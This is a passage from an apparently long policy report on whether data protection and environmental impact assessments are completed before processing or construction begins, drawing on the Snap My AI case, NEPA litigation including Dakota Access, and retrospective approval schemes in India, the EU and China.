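During its investigation of Snap, the ICO reviewed one DPIA after another while the product, a chatbot called My AI, stayed on the market. Snap built My AI on OpenAI's technology and added it to its messaging app Snapchat, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. Many Snapchat users were teenagers.

Snap completed a DPIA for its My AI chatbot before launch and revised it several times as the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked questions. On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have required Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had adequately assessed those risks.

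Snap then produced a fifth version, dated 22 November 2023, with a much fuller account of the processing and the risks to children. The ICO concluded that this version complied with Article 35 and closed the case in May 2024 without a final notice. Enforcement notices are meant to make an organisation correct a failing, so the ICO had little left to order once Snap had an acceptable DPIA. It could have considered a fine for the earlier period, but instead warned the rest of the industry that it expected companies to assess generative AI before bringing it to market.

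The threat of a stop order evidently improved Snap's DPIA. The company produced the fifth version less than seven weeks after the preliminary notice, and the ICO said that Snap had also demonstrated appropriate safeguards. But this was nearly nine months after subscribers got the chatbot, which remained available to UK users throughout. Another company could reasonably conclude that it can launch with a weak DPIA and repair it if the regulator objects. It would risk the regulator acting faster next time, or being unable to repair the DPIA without withdrawing the product.

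### Do fines change the timing?

Most of these fines are small for the organisations that received them. FC Barcelona paid about €3.50 per member. Aena's fine of €10,043,002 was less than one day's revenue, based on its 2024 revenue of about €5.8 billion. The fine is just above the fixed €10 million limit, so the AEPD must have used the limit based on turnover, which for that revenue is around €116 million.

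The fines also come late. By the time a regulator decides, the census is complete or the trade fair is over, and the controller has already benefited. A company has a financial reason to go ahead if it expects to gain more from launching early than it would lose from a small, distant and uncertain fine. It is hard to say how often companies reason this way. A football club earns little from a members' census, and a school canteen gains nothing that would justify deliberately risking a fine, so in these cases ignorance or haste seems a more likely explanation than calculation.

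Supporters of fines can reply that the amounts could increase. La Liga, Spain's professional football league, received a €1 million fine for introducing biometric entry checks at stadiums without first doing a DPIA, according to Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*. Aena's fine was ten times as large. A company planning face recognition in Spain today has far more reason to worry than GSMA had in 2021. Decisions such as the one on FC Barcelona also show other controllers what a DPIA must contain, which helps those who would comply if they knew how.

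It is not known whether any of this has made controllers start DPIAs earlier. A researcher would have to compare the dates of DPIAs before and after a large fine, preferably using controllers in a country that issued no such fine as a comparison group. The AEPD fined GSMA again in July 2026, but that case can't show whether the first fine deterred it. MLex's *GSMA fined €50,000 in Spain for over-collecting data of trade fair visitors* (2026) reports that the second fine was for collecting excessive identity data from nearly 100,000 visitors to the 2023 congress. That congress ended in early March 2023, about three weeks before GSMA learned of its first fine.

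### Powers to halt processing

An order to stop prevents the controller from using its system immediately, so it should affect a launch decision more than a fine two years later. In Aena's case, the AEPD also reportedly suspended the face recognition programme until the company had a valid DPIA. Aena said after the decision that it wanted boarding by face recognition to resume "as soon as possible", so it had a strong reason to finish the assessment.

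Regulators find it harder to use their power to ban processing once people depend on a system. In July 2022 the Danish regulator banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software in its schools, after finding that the municipality had not adequately assessed the risks to pupils. In September it suspended the ban to give the municipality time to comply. Teachers had built their lessons around the laptops, and much of the burden of enforcing the ban would have fallen on the pupils.

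A regulator can sometimes issue a warning before a system launches. On 25 October 2023, a Spanish news site reported that La Liga was seeking a contractor to build face recognition for stadium entrances. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, confirmed the story on La Liga's procurement page and issued a formal warning. La Liga could still have changed the specification or cancelled the tender at little expense. But the AEPD learned of the plan from the press. Since most DPIAs never go to the regulator, early warnings depend partly on whether it happens to hear about a project some other way.

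A late DPIA can stop a project without an order from the regulator. In another Spanish case, an organisation told the AEPD that it had tested face recognition to check who was authorised to use its recharging points. The tests ran from January 2023 to the second half of 2024 and used real people's biometric data. The organisation dropped the method as unworkable after starting a DPIA that it never finished. The DPIA may have influenced that decision, but it should have done so before the tests began, about 18 months earlier.

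### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Neither the UK nor the EU has changed when a DPIA is due. An earlier British bill would have replaced DPIAs with lighter "assessments of high-risk processing", but Parliament left that proposal out of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to the Law Society Gazette. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, confirms that the Act does not replace the UK's version of GDPR. The Act does strengthen the regulator's investigative powers, which now include requiring an organisation to produce a report on a specified matter, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Such a report could cover when the organisation completed a DPIA and when it launched the system.

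The European Commission proposed changes to GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Each national regulator now publishes its own list of processing that needs a DPIA. A May 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, would replace these with one European list and add a second list of processing that doesn't need a DPIA. It also provides for a common template and method. The text does not amend the first paragraph of Article 35, which requires the assessment "prior to the processing". In a joint statement, the EU's data protection authorities called common templates and lists a step in the right direction (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

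A single list would remove some of the doubt at the screening stage, and a controller could no longer argue that its plan needs a DPIA in one country but not in another. The list of exempt processing could reduce the number of DPIAs, depending on its contents. None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported the next day that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

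The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators work together, adopted a draft common template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in March 2026 and took comments until 9 June (EDPB 2026). Once the template is final, the national regulators will either adopt it or make their own templates compatible with it. The draft has separate fields for the system's estimated launch date, the date the controller completed the DPIA and the date a responsible official approved it. A regulator that collected these three dates from a random sample of controllers would have part of the data it needs to calculate a compliance rate.

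The draft would catch late DPIAs less well. It includes the estimated launch date but not the actual one, so a DPIA finished after launch can appear to be on time if the launch was moved earlier. The only reasons it lists for doing a DPIA are new processing and existing processing whose risks have changed. Neither describes a controller that is finally assessing a system it has run unchanged for years.

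## Do environmental impact statements precede construction in the United States?

US agencies normally finish an environmental impact statement (EIS) before they approve a project that needs one, and a builder cannot lawfully start the work that requires approval until the agency grants it. The main studies count lawsuits and years of review, but none gives the share of projects that started construction too early. In the best-known exceptions, an agency relied on a shorter review, and a court ruled only after the project had started that the agency should have prepared an EIS. The Dakota Access oil pipeline operated for nearly nine years before the government approved its main river crossing on the basis of an EIS.

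### From exclusion to permit

NEPA applies to a private project only if a federal agency controls or funds some part of it. When it applies to a clean energy project, the usual reason is that the project crosses federal or tribal land or receives a federal grant or loan, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026). About 95 per cent of US solar capacity is on private land, and most solar projects need no NEPA review.

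The agency then decides whether the action needs an EIS, a shorter environmental assessment or neither. Skipping both is called a categorical exclusion and can take as little as a day or two. If an environmental assessment shows no significant impact, the agency publishes that finding and the review ends. Zapatka and Landau found that 91 per cent of about 32,000 energy reviews ended in an exclusion. Many exclusions cover research grants and paperwork, though, so this doesn't mean that 91 per cent of energy construction escaped study.

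For an EIS, the agency publishes a notice of intent, then a draft that compares alternatives, and then a final version that responds to public comments. It then announces its choice in a record of decision and issues the permit, lease or funding. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, reports a median of 2.8 months between the final EIS and the record of decision in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

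NEPA binds only the federal agency, so it is usually another law that stops a company from building too early. A company needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland, a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to build an interstate gas pipeline, and a right of way to run a power line across federal land. If it starts without the required approval, it risks penalties and an order to restore the site. The Corps can sometimes legalise such work afterwards, and some other countries have granted environmental approval to whole projects that were already built.

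This requirement applies only to the part of a project under federal control. A developer can usually buy land, order steel and build on private ground on both sides of a river while the agency is still studying the crossing. By the time the agency decides, a refusal would leave everything the developer has built on the two banks unconnected.

### Suing an agency

NEPA itself gives no one a right to sue, so opponents rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which allows courts to set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. They must challenge a final decision, such as a record of decision, a finding of no significant impact or an exclusion, generally within six years, though some projects have shorter limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* notes that NEPA does not dictate the result. The judge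 therefore reads the agency's file only to decide whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects and the alternatives.

To sue, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, such as damage to a river where they fish, and an organisation usually needs a member who could show one. The lack of a study is not enough by itself, and some privacy suits have failed for that reason. NEPA generally does not protect against losing money to a competitor.

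Filing a suit does not stop the project. To stop it, the plaintiff needs an injunction, a court order that forbids someone to act. The judge can grant a preliminary injunction before deciding the case. If the agency loses, the judge can also cancel its approval (vacatur) or leave the approval in force while the agency repairs its study. Vacatur halts a project that cannot lawfully proceed without the approval, but it may have much less effect once the project is built.

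### A promise before the study

A federal appeals court decided *Metcalf v. Daley* in 2000 based on when the federal fisheries agency did its environmental study. In March 1996 the agency signed an agreement to help the Makah, a tribe in Washington State, seek an international quota for hunting grey whales. It wrote an environmental assessment only afterwards, and in October 1997 it found no significant impact.

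The court ruled two to one that the agency had assessed the hunt too late. An agency must finish its review before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and this agency had already committed itself to the hunt by signing the agreement. The majority doubted that officials could assess the plan objectively after promising to support it. The court ordered a new assessment, but the Makah had already killed a whale in May 1999. The second assessment also found no significant impact, and in 2002 the same court told the agency to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

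Under *Metcalf*, plaintiffs can challenge an assessment completed before a project starts but after the agency has made its main decision. An agency may still favour a project, negotiate over it and pay for planning before the assessment, as long as it makes no irreversible commitment.

### Limits on injunctions

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to halt a project while the agency completes its study. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) concerned naval training off southern California with sonar that can injure whales. The Navy had prepared an environmental assessment, and a lower court ordered it to restrict the sonar. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. It held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible injury to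 the animals. The Court did accept that acting without an EIS can do harm by leaving officials ignorant of the risks, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions Phase 1* later quoted that passage.

*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned a genetically modified alfalfa that the Department of Agriculture had approved for unrestricted planting after only an environmental assessment. Farmers had sown about 220,000 acres by the time a judge ruled that the department needed an environmental impact statement (EIS). He cancelled the approval and also banned nearly all new planting. The Supreme Court overturned the ban, holding that a NEPA violation does not automatically justify an injunction and that a judge should not add one if cancelling the agency's decision is sufficient. The cancellation stood, so new planting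 remained unlawful unless the department allowed some of it. The department finished the EIS that December and approved the crop again in January 2011.

In *Monsanto*, vacating the approval was enough to stop new planting, because each new planting depended on that approval. But the judge let farmers keep growing and harvesting the alfalfa already in the ground, under conditions.

### Dakota Access

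The Dakota Access pipeline carries crude oil 1,174 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. Oil pipelines, unlike interstate gas pipelines, need no general federal approval, and about 99 per cent of the route crosses private land. The company could therefore build most of the line without waiting for a NEPA review. But it needed permission to drill under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation.

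In July 2016 the Army Corps published an environmental assessment of the crossing and found no significant impact. The tribe, which feared that a spill would contaminate its drinking water, sued within days. That December the Army withheld the easement, the right to cross the federal land, to consider other routes, and in January 2017 it announced that it would prepare an EIS. President Trump took office two days later and called for a faster decision. The Corps dropped the EIS and granted the easement in February, and the company began commercial service in June.

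Two weeks later Judge James Boasberg ruled that the assessment had not adequately addressed several matters, including how a spill would affect the tribe's fishing and hunting. He left the approval in force while the Corps did more work. In March 2020, still not satisfied, he ordered an EIS. That July he cancelled the easement and told the company to shut the pipeline down and empty it.

An appeals court suspended the shutdown before the deadline. In January 2021 it upheld the order for an EIS and the cancellation of the easement, but it reversed the shutdown because Boasberg had not made the findings that *Monsanto* requires for an injunction. The pipeline kept operating on federal land without a valid easement. The Corps could have acted to stop the oil but chose not to. In May 2021 Boasberg declined to order a new shutdown because the tribe had not shown that irreparable harm was likely.

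The tribe tried again in late 2024, arguing that the pipeline could not operate without an easement. According to the Kiowa County Press' *Army Corps grants final approval for Dakota Access Pipeline*, the judge concluded that the Corps had discretion to leave the pipeline open until the EIS was complete. The tribe could then challenge the Corps again.

In May 2026, more than six years after the order for an EIS, the Corps issued its record of decision and granted the easement. Dura (2026) reports in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access* that the pipeline had operated continuously since mid-2017. On 9 October the tribe sued to overturn the decision. Mindock (2026) reports in *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota* that this year's approvals nearly doubled the amount of oil the pipeline may carry.

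The company and its supporters argued that a shutdown would be costly and would push oil onto trains, which also spill. That argument grew stronger with every year the pipeline ran. In 2016 the alternatives to the crossing were other possible routes, but by the time the Corps wrote the EIS, it had to consider abandoning or digging up a working pipe. The Corps might have approved the same route after an EIS in 2016, but the tribe lost the chance to argue against the route while changing it was still relatively cheap.

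### How often opponents sue and win

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reviewed government data on 1,499 suits filed between 2001 and 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. The total number of decisions, about 51,000 a year, is also an estimate, because nobody keeps a central count of exclusions and assessments. Nearly all of those decisions were exclusions.

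The risk of a lawsuit is far higher for large projects. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, followed 355 projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 per cent of them in court before development, and 89 per cent of those cases included a NEPA claim. The litigation rate was 50 per cent for pipelines and almost two-thirds for solar. *Is America Done with Clean Energy?* (2025), from the research institute Resources for the Future, puts the rate for projects with an EIS at nearly a third for solar and about half for wind. Neither solar figure is a reliable forecast for the next project, because so few solar projects complete an EIS that a handful of suits can change the rate substantially.

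Agencies win most of these cases. Two Breakthrough Institute reports cover different courts. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers only appeals, and *The Procedural Hangover* also covers trial courts. The most recent figure comes from the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP).

| Source | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | Suits, 2001–2013 | Government won 63%, lost 19%; the rest were settlements or other outcomes |
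| Breakthrough Institute, appeals | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Agencies won about 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute, all courts | More than 1,400 cases | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered the agency to fix it |
| NAEP | Appeals in 2025 | Government won 72%, or 78% counting partial wins |

These percentages don't measure the quality of the reviews. Opponents choose which decisions to challenge, and agencies may settle their weakest cases. The government also won some cases on procedural grounds, such as a plaintiff's lack of standing. The share of final EISs that courts found inadequate is a better measure of the risk to an agency. Ruple and Race put it at 6.9 per cent between 2005 and 2013, which is high enough to justify a lot of legal work on a billion-dollar project.

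The median project in the Breakthrough Institute's larger sample spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 per cent spent more than six years there. Among the appeals, an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental study and the end of the case. The Breakthrough Institute describes litigation as delay, but a builder can often continue during a suit unless a judge intervenes. Plaintiffs won temporary orders in only 128 of the suits from 2001 to 2013, or about one in 12. But lenders may refuse to finance a project while a suit is pending, and a count of court orders would not capture that delay.

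### How long an EIS takes

The average environmental impact statement took 4.5 years from notice of intent to record of decision between 2010 and 2018, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, and 3.8 years between 2021 and 2024. A few very slow cases raise both averages. The median fell from 3.5 years to 2.5 over the same periods.

CEQ's headline figure for 2024 is even lower, a median of 2.2 years, but it only counts time up to the final EIS. Comparing it with the old 4.5-year average would exaggerate the improvement, because one is a median and the other a mean, and they end at different points. The data also exclude unfinished reviews and work that agencies did before the notice of intent.

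Some projects move faster. In *How Long Does It Take?* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025), almost two-thirds of the solar and wind projects studied completed their NEPA reviews in one to two years, though some took much longer.

### The changes of 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to complete an EIS and one year to complete an environmental assessment. The agency can extend either deadline in writing, but only by as much time as it needs to finish. The Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR 1501.10* (2024) set out these terms before CEQ withdrew its rules. If the agency misses the deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away, but still can't start without the permit. Agencies completed 41 per cent of the EISs they issued in 2024 within two years, although many of those reviews began before the deadline existed.

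Congress also limited the length of the documents. Zapatka and Landau found that the median energy EIS fell from 260 pages to 212, but 35 per cent of those completed since the change still exceed 300 pages, the limit for the most complex projects. They did not count appendices, which have no limit, so some of the reduction may come from material moved into them.

The government-wide regulations dated from 1978 and rested partly on an order by President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) concluded that it might no longer have authority to bind other agencies. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew the rules effective 11 April. CEQ received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and confirmed the withdrawal without changes in January 2026.

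Between those two steps, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*, the Utah railway case. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) welcomed the ruling as a "course correction" because it told judges to defer substantially to reasonable agency choices about what an EIS should cover. The Court complained that fear of litigation was making agencies' reviews slower and their documents longer.

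Under a 2025 amendment, sponsors can also pay 125 per cent of the expected cost of a review to have an environmental assessment completed within 180 days or an EIS within a year. The Department of the Interior has added procedures for these reviews to its handbook, according to JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures*, and its bureaus can now choose whether to seek public comment.

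#### Emergencies

Agencies have long been able to depart from the usual NEPA review in emergencies. In the sonar dispute, CEQ allowed the Navy to substitute other arrangements, but the lower courts did not accept that training planned long in advance was an emergency. The Department of the Interior kept an emergency provision in its final rule of February 2026. According to Policy Risk's *Interior Dept Ditches NEPA Rules for a Handy Handbook Switch*, the provision lets officials act against an imminent threat to life, property or important resources without a NEPA review, although they should consider the probable effects as far as practicable.

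President Trump applied the idea more broadly when he declared an energy emergency in 2025. For certain energy projects, agencies now limit environmental assessments to 14 days and EISs to 28, according to Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. Solar and wind projects do not qualify. In May 2025 the Interior Department approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day assessment. These reviews still come before the decision, so the agency meets the timing rule. But 28 days is little time to commission new fieldwork or redesign a project in response to objections, so the agency has to rely heavily on information it already holds.

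### What remains of the timing rule

The statute, as it stood before the permitting law of 3 December 2026, still required an EIS to accompany the proposal, because CEQ could not repeal that requirement by withdrawing regulations. The statute contained much less about what could be done before the review was complete. The old regulations filled this gap. Until the record of decision, they barred any action on a proposal that would harm the environment or limit the choice of alternatives.

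Agencies now write their own procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Implementation Guidance* includes a template that agencies are encouraged, but not required, to follow. Interior's previous rules, *43 CFR Part 46* (2025), had a section on limiting actions during the analysis. The department has since moved most of its procedures into a handbook, which it can update more easily than regulations, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). An agency that limits early action only in a handbook can relax the limit without a formal rulemaking, and a plaintiff may struggle to persuade a judge that the handbook is binding. Reviews that were well advanced continue under the older procedures, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of the Interior Finalizes Major Overhaul of NEPA Implementing Regulations*.

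The case law on timing also survives, though it is weaker. *Seven County* did not overrule *Metcalf*, but *Metcalf* relied partly on regulations that no longer exist. The deference judges now owe agencies probably matters less for timing than for content. How far an EIS should trace a railway's effects is a matter of judgement, but a judge can tell from the dates whether an agency signed a contract before it studied the effects. The remedy is less certain, because a plaintiff who proves that a study came late must still persuade the judge to cancel the approval or stop the work.

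### Caution or delay?

Critics and defenders of NEPA use much of the same evidence. Defenders say agencies study impacts first because courts can cancel an approval. Ruple and Race argue that the burden of litigation is small and that hurried reviews may attract more lawsuits. The Forest Service, for example, finishes its EISs faster than most agencies and faces more challenges. But their comparison covers only eight agencies or groups of agencies, the link between speed and lawsuits is not statistically significant, and the Forest Service also makes unusually contentious decisions about logging. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, adds that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

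Critics reply that the low litigation rate misses the main effect of suits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in an essay excerpted in Forest Policy Pub's *Institute for Progress Post on Permitting Reform and NEPA* (2023) that the expectation of a suit shapes agencies' decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts Ruple and Race's data but argues that it supports reform. Judges are much less deferential about a subject that an agency left out altogether, according to a passage by Bennon and Wilson in Forest Policy Pub's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), so agencies study everything an opponent might raise. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 EISs, most of them under 15 pages long, while the EIS for the Utah railway ran to more than 3,600 pages.

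Delay can also damage the environment. In 2012 the Forest Service approved the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued the following year over the threatened northern spotted owl. A judge halted the work in 2017, the Forest Service supplied more analysis, and the last appeal ended in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had begun in earnest, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole project area. The Breakthrough Institute concedes that nobody can tell how much difference the thinning would have made. The judge had also found the original study deficient, so a better one in 2012 might have avoided the halt.

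Both sides are probably right about the incentive. An agency that fears a court will cancel its approval has reason to finish its study before it decides, but also to make the study longer than it needs to be. They disagree about whether studies can be shortened and still be finished before the decision. *Seven County* and the page limits are attempts to do this, but it is too soon to tell whether they will work. If judges now rarely cancel approvals, agencies may write shorter studies on time, or they may decide first and treat the study as a formality.

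Lawsuit data alone can't show whether environmental impact statements precede construction. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), the law professor Eric Biber objects that the Breakthrough Institute looked only at projects that ended up in court, while the threat of a suit may have improved or worsened many others. He proposes following every project in an important category, such as transmission lines, from proposal through review to any litigation. If researchers also recorded when construction started on each project, they would have the first direct measure of how often it started before the impact statement was finished in that category.

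## What happens when environmental approval can come afterwards?

India, the European Union and China all require some projects to have an environmental assessment before they are built, but they let some developers who skipped this step regularise their projects, which means obtaining approval late and keeping what they have built. Critics say this encourages companies to build first and apply later. Court records and simple arithmetic make that plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many developers respond this way.

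### India's two schemes

Under a 2006 government notification, the developer of a listed project in India must obtain an environmental clearance before any construction or land preparation, except for securing the site. Officials decide how much study the project needs, members of the public comment, and experts appraise the result. Until April 2024, building without clearance was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (a little over $1,000), or both. It now carries civil penalties instead. But neither the notification nor the Act behind it specifies what should happen to the project itself. SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance* describes a ruling in which the Supreme Court identified this gap.

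The environment ministry tried to fill this gap twice. On 14 March 2017 it gave developers already in breach six months to apply for clearance. They had to pay for an assessment of the damage, for repairs and for compensation, and experts could still reject their applications. The ministry presented this as a one-time measure. On 7 July 2021 it issued an office memorandum, an administrative instruction, with similar conditions but no closing date, so a developer who broke ground without clearance in 2022 could also apply.

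### Three Vanashakti rulings

The environmental group Vanashakti challenged both schemes. On 16 May 2025 two Supreme Court judges, A.S. Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan, struck them down and barred the government from creating a similar scheme by executive instruction. They called approval after the fact "alien to environmental jurisprudence" and held that developers who had built without clearance could not appeal to fairness.

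The property developers' association CREDAI asked the Court to reconsider, and on 18 November 2025 a three-judge bench recalled the ruling by two votes to one. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai and Justice K. Vinod Chandran held that the first bench had not properly considered earlier decisions that had tolerated late clearance. Mongabay-India's *Supreme Court rolls back order banning post facto environmental clearance* (2025) reports that the Court also warned of "devastating effects" on completed and nearly completed projects, and that developers argued money already invested would be wasted. According to SCC Online's *Ex-Post Environmental Clearances*, the majority would have confined late clearance to activities that the rules permit anyway, usually with a penalty, so a factory in an area where factories are banned could not be regularised.

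Justice Bhuyan, who had sat on the first bench, dissented. Verdictum, a legal news site, reports that he cited Delhi's deadly smog and urged the Court not to backtrack on sound environmental law. He thought the Court could have addressed individual hardship by clarifying one paragraph of the May ruling. Down To Earth's *SC’s decision to recall Vanashakti judgement risks making prior environmental clearance optional* argues that a clearance granted after construction can no longer prevent anything.

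The recall only reopened the case, and a new bench of three judges gave the final ruling on 29 July 2026, in a judgment written by Justice Joymalya Bagchi. The court upheld the 2017 scheme because it covered a closed group of existing violators and the ministry had made it through the proper legislative procedure, including a period for public objections. It quashed the 2021 memorandum, which it called "a perpetual amnesty scheme". It reasoned that an administrative instruction could not override the 2006 notification, and that once a project is standing, officials can no longer meaningfully compare alternatives or consult the public.

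The Court also ruled that a developer who builds without clearance ordinarily faces closure, demolition where warranted, and the cost of repairing the damage, even after paying the statutory penalty. In future, the government can make exceptions only by formal notification, for a limited group of projects, and where the public interest outweighs the violation.

But the Court did not apply this rule to projects that had already applied for clearance. Clearances granted under either scheme remain valid unless someone challenges them on other grounds, and officials will process the pending applications. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III*, the main reason was that cancelling the clearances would have affected public projects worth nearly 200 billion rupees (about $2 billion), including a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and plants for treating industrial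 waste water. The Court reasoned that the law would have allowed these projects anyway, so demolishing and rebuilding them with new clearances would do more environmental harm than it prevented.

That is a good argument against knocking down a hospital that officials would have approved with the same site and design. But a timely assessment might have led to a different site or design, and nobody can now find out. *Post Facto Environmental Clearance* (Pabreja and Kurian, 2026) adds a cancer research institute in Tamil Nadu to the list of projects involved in the dispute. Public bodies committed some of these breaches, and the Court directed that any future amnesty must include disciplinary action and personal liability for the officials responsible.

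Several commentators doubt that the ruling will change much. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* points out that the Court criticised the memorandum for treating violators almost as well as law-abiding developers, but then gave much the same treatment to everyone who had already applied. The Leaflet's *Vanashakti III Doesn't Close the Door on Ex-Post Facto Environmental Clearance* calls the judgment a blueprint for the next round of regularisation, because it shows the government how to write an amnesty that will survive in court. The environmental lawyer Ritwick Dutta, in *A weak legal foundation*, expects the ruling to do little to deter future violators. The Court also kept its constitutional power to allow late clearance in exceptional cases.

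### Derrybrien and the rule in EU law

The leading European case concerns a 70-turbine wind farm on a mountain at Derrybrien, in the west of Ireland. Contractors building it cleared large areas of forest and dug out peat up to 5.5 metres deep. In October 2003 this caused a landslide two kilometres long, according to *Environmental impact assessment*, a notice of the European Commission's later court action. The slide killed fish, damaged rivers and affected farms and the local water supply. Residents sent a report to the Commission in 2004, according to Fieldfisher's *State fined €5m for failure*, and the Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice.

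In July 2008, in case C-215/06, the Court ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by letting the wind farm go ahead without a proper environmental impact assessment. It also considered Ireland's system of retention permission, which let people who had built without permission apply for it afterwards. The Court held that EU countries may allow late approval only as an exception, and must not let developers use it to get around the rules. Ireland granted retention permission even in ordinary cases. The Court thought this could encourage developers not to check whether their projects needed an assessment.

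In a 2017 case about Italian biogas plants, the Court added that a late assessment must cover the effects a plant has had since it was built. Otherwise, a developer could count damage the plant had already done as part of the existing environment.

In response to the 2008 ruling, Ireland created substitute consent, a new procedure for retrospective assessments. The wind farm's operator, a subsidiary of the mostly state-owned electricity company ESB, did not use it, according to CDE Almería's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply*. The Commission went back to court and asked for a lump sum of at least €1.685 million, plus €12,264 a day.

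The second judgment, *European Commission v Ireland* (C-261/18, 2019), was harsher. More than 11 years after the first ruling, the Court ordered Ireland to pay €5 million plus €15,000 for every further day without compliance, according to its press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019). The Court rejected Ireland's argument that the operator was entitled to rely on its existing permissions. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* explains that a project does not become lawful just because the deadline for challenging it has passed, although the operator may claim compensation from the state for its losses.

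ESB applied for substitute consent on 21 August 2020, according to a minister's statement to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). The application came after nine months of daily fines, following 11 years in which the judgment was not enforced and ESB did not apply. Taxpayers paid the penalty, however. By December 2022 the minister's department had paid €15.98 million (Oireachtas, 2022), which equals the lump sum plus 732 days of fines.

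In February 2022 the planning board refused consent. The following month ESB announced that it would permanently close and dismantle the wind farm, which had generated electricity for about 16 years. Irish Legal News' *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm* reports that the daily fine ended once Ireland had taken the necessary measures. A retrospective assessment can lead to refusal, but the operator applied for this one nearly 17 years after the landslide.

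### China's change of price

Under China's Environmental Impact Assessment Law of 2002, a company could start building without an approved assessment and still avoid a fine. If officials caught it, they ordered it to stop and to file the missing documents by a deadline. The company risked a fine, of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, only if it missed that deadline.

An amendment that took effect in September 2016 removed the option of getting approval after work had started. Officials can now stop the work, fine the company between 1 and 5 per cent of the project's total investment, and order it to restore the site. The table shows the fines for projects of different sizes.

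| Total investment | Highest fine before 2016 | Fine since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million yuan | 200,000 yuan | 20,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| 20 million yuan | 200,000 yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |
| 1 billion yuan | 200,000 yuan | 10 million to 50 million yuan |

The maximum fine rose 250-fold for the largest project in the table and fell by half for the smallest, although the company behind the smallest project now risks a fine for its first offence.

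Even the new maximum fine may be worth paying. Suppose a factory costs 1 billion yuan and will earn 100 million yuan a year. If starting early lets it open a year sooner, the company gains 100 million yuan and pays a fine of at most 50 million. The company only comes out ahead if officials let construction continue, so the power to stop the work probably matters more than the fine.

The amendment did not end late approval either. In 2018 the environment ministry advised that a company that had started early could still submit an assessment voluntarily, and that officials should consider it. It also advised that officials could not fine a company for starting early if they discovered the offence more than two years after construction finished.

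It is not clear whether more Chinese companies now finish their assessments on time. The number of fines is not a reliable measure, because it can rise when violations increase or when inspections become stricter, and the central government began sending inspection teams to the provinces around when the law changed. A better test would compare the share of projects that had approval when construction began, before and after September 2016. Projects on either side of 4 million yuan would be especially useful, since the maximum fine rose for projects above that amount and fell for those below it.

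### Does late approval encourage building first?

The argument that late approval encourages developers to build first rests on what they expect to lose. Suppose a developer would gain 60 million by starting a year early on works that cost 500 million. The fine for building without approval is 20 million, and the developer is certain to be caught. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the authorities will order demolition, the expected loss is 70 million (the fine plus 10 per cent of the cost of the works), so the developer waits. If a route to late approval reduces that chance to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 30 million and the developer builds, even though the fine has not changed.

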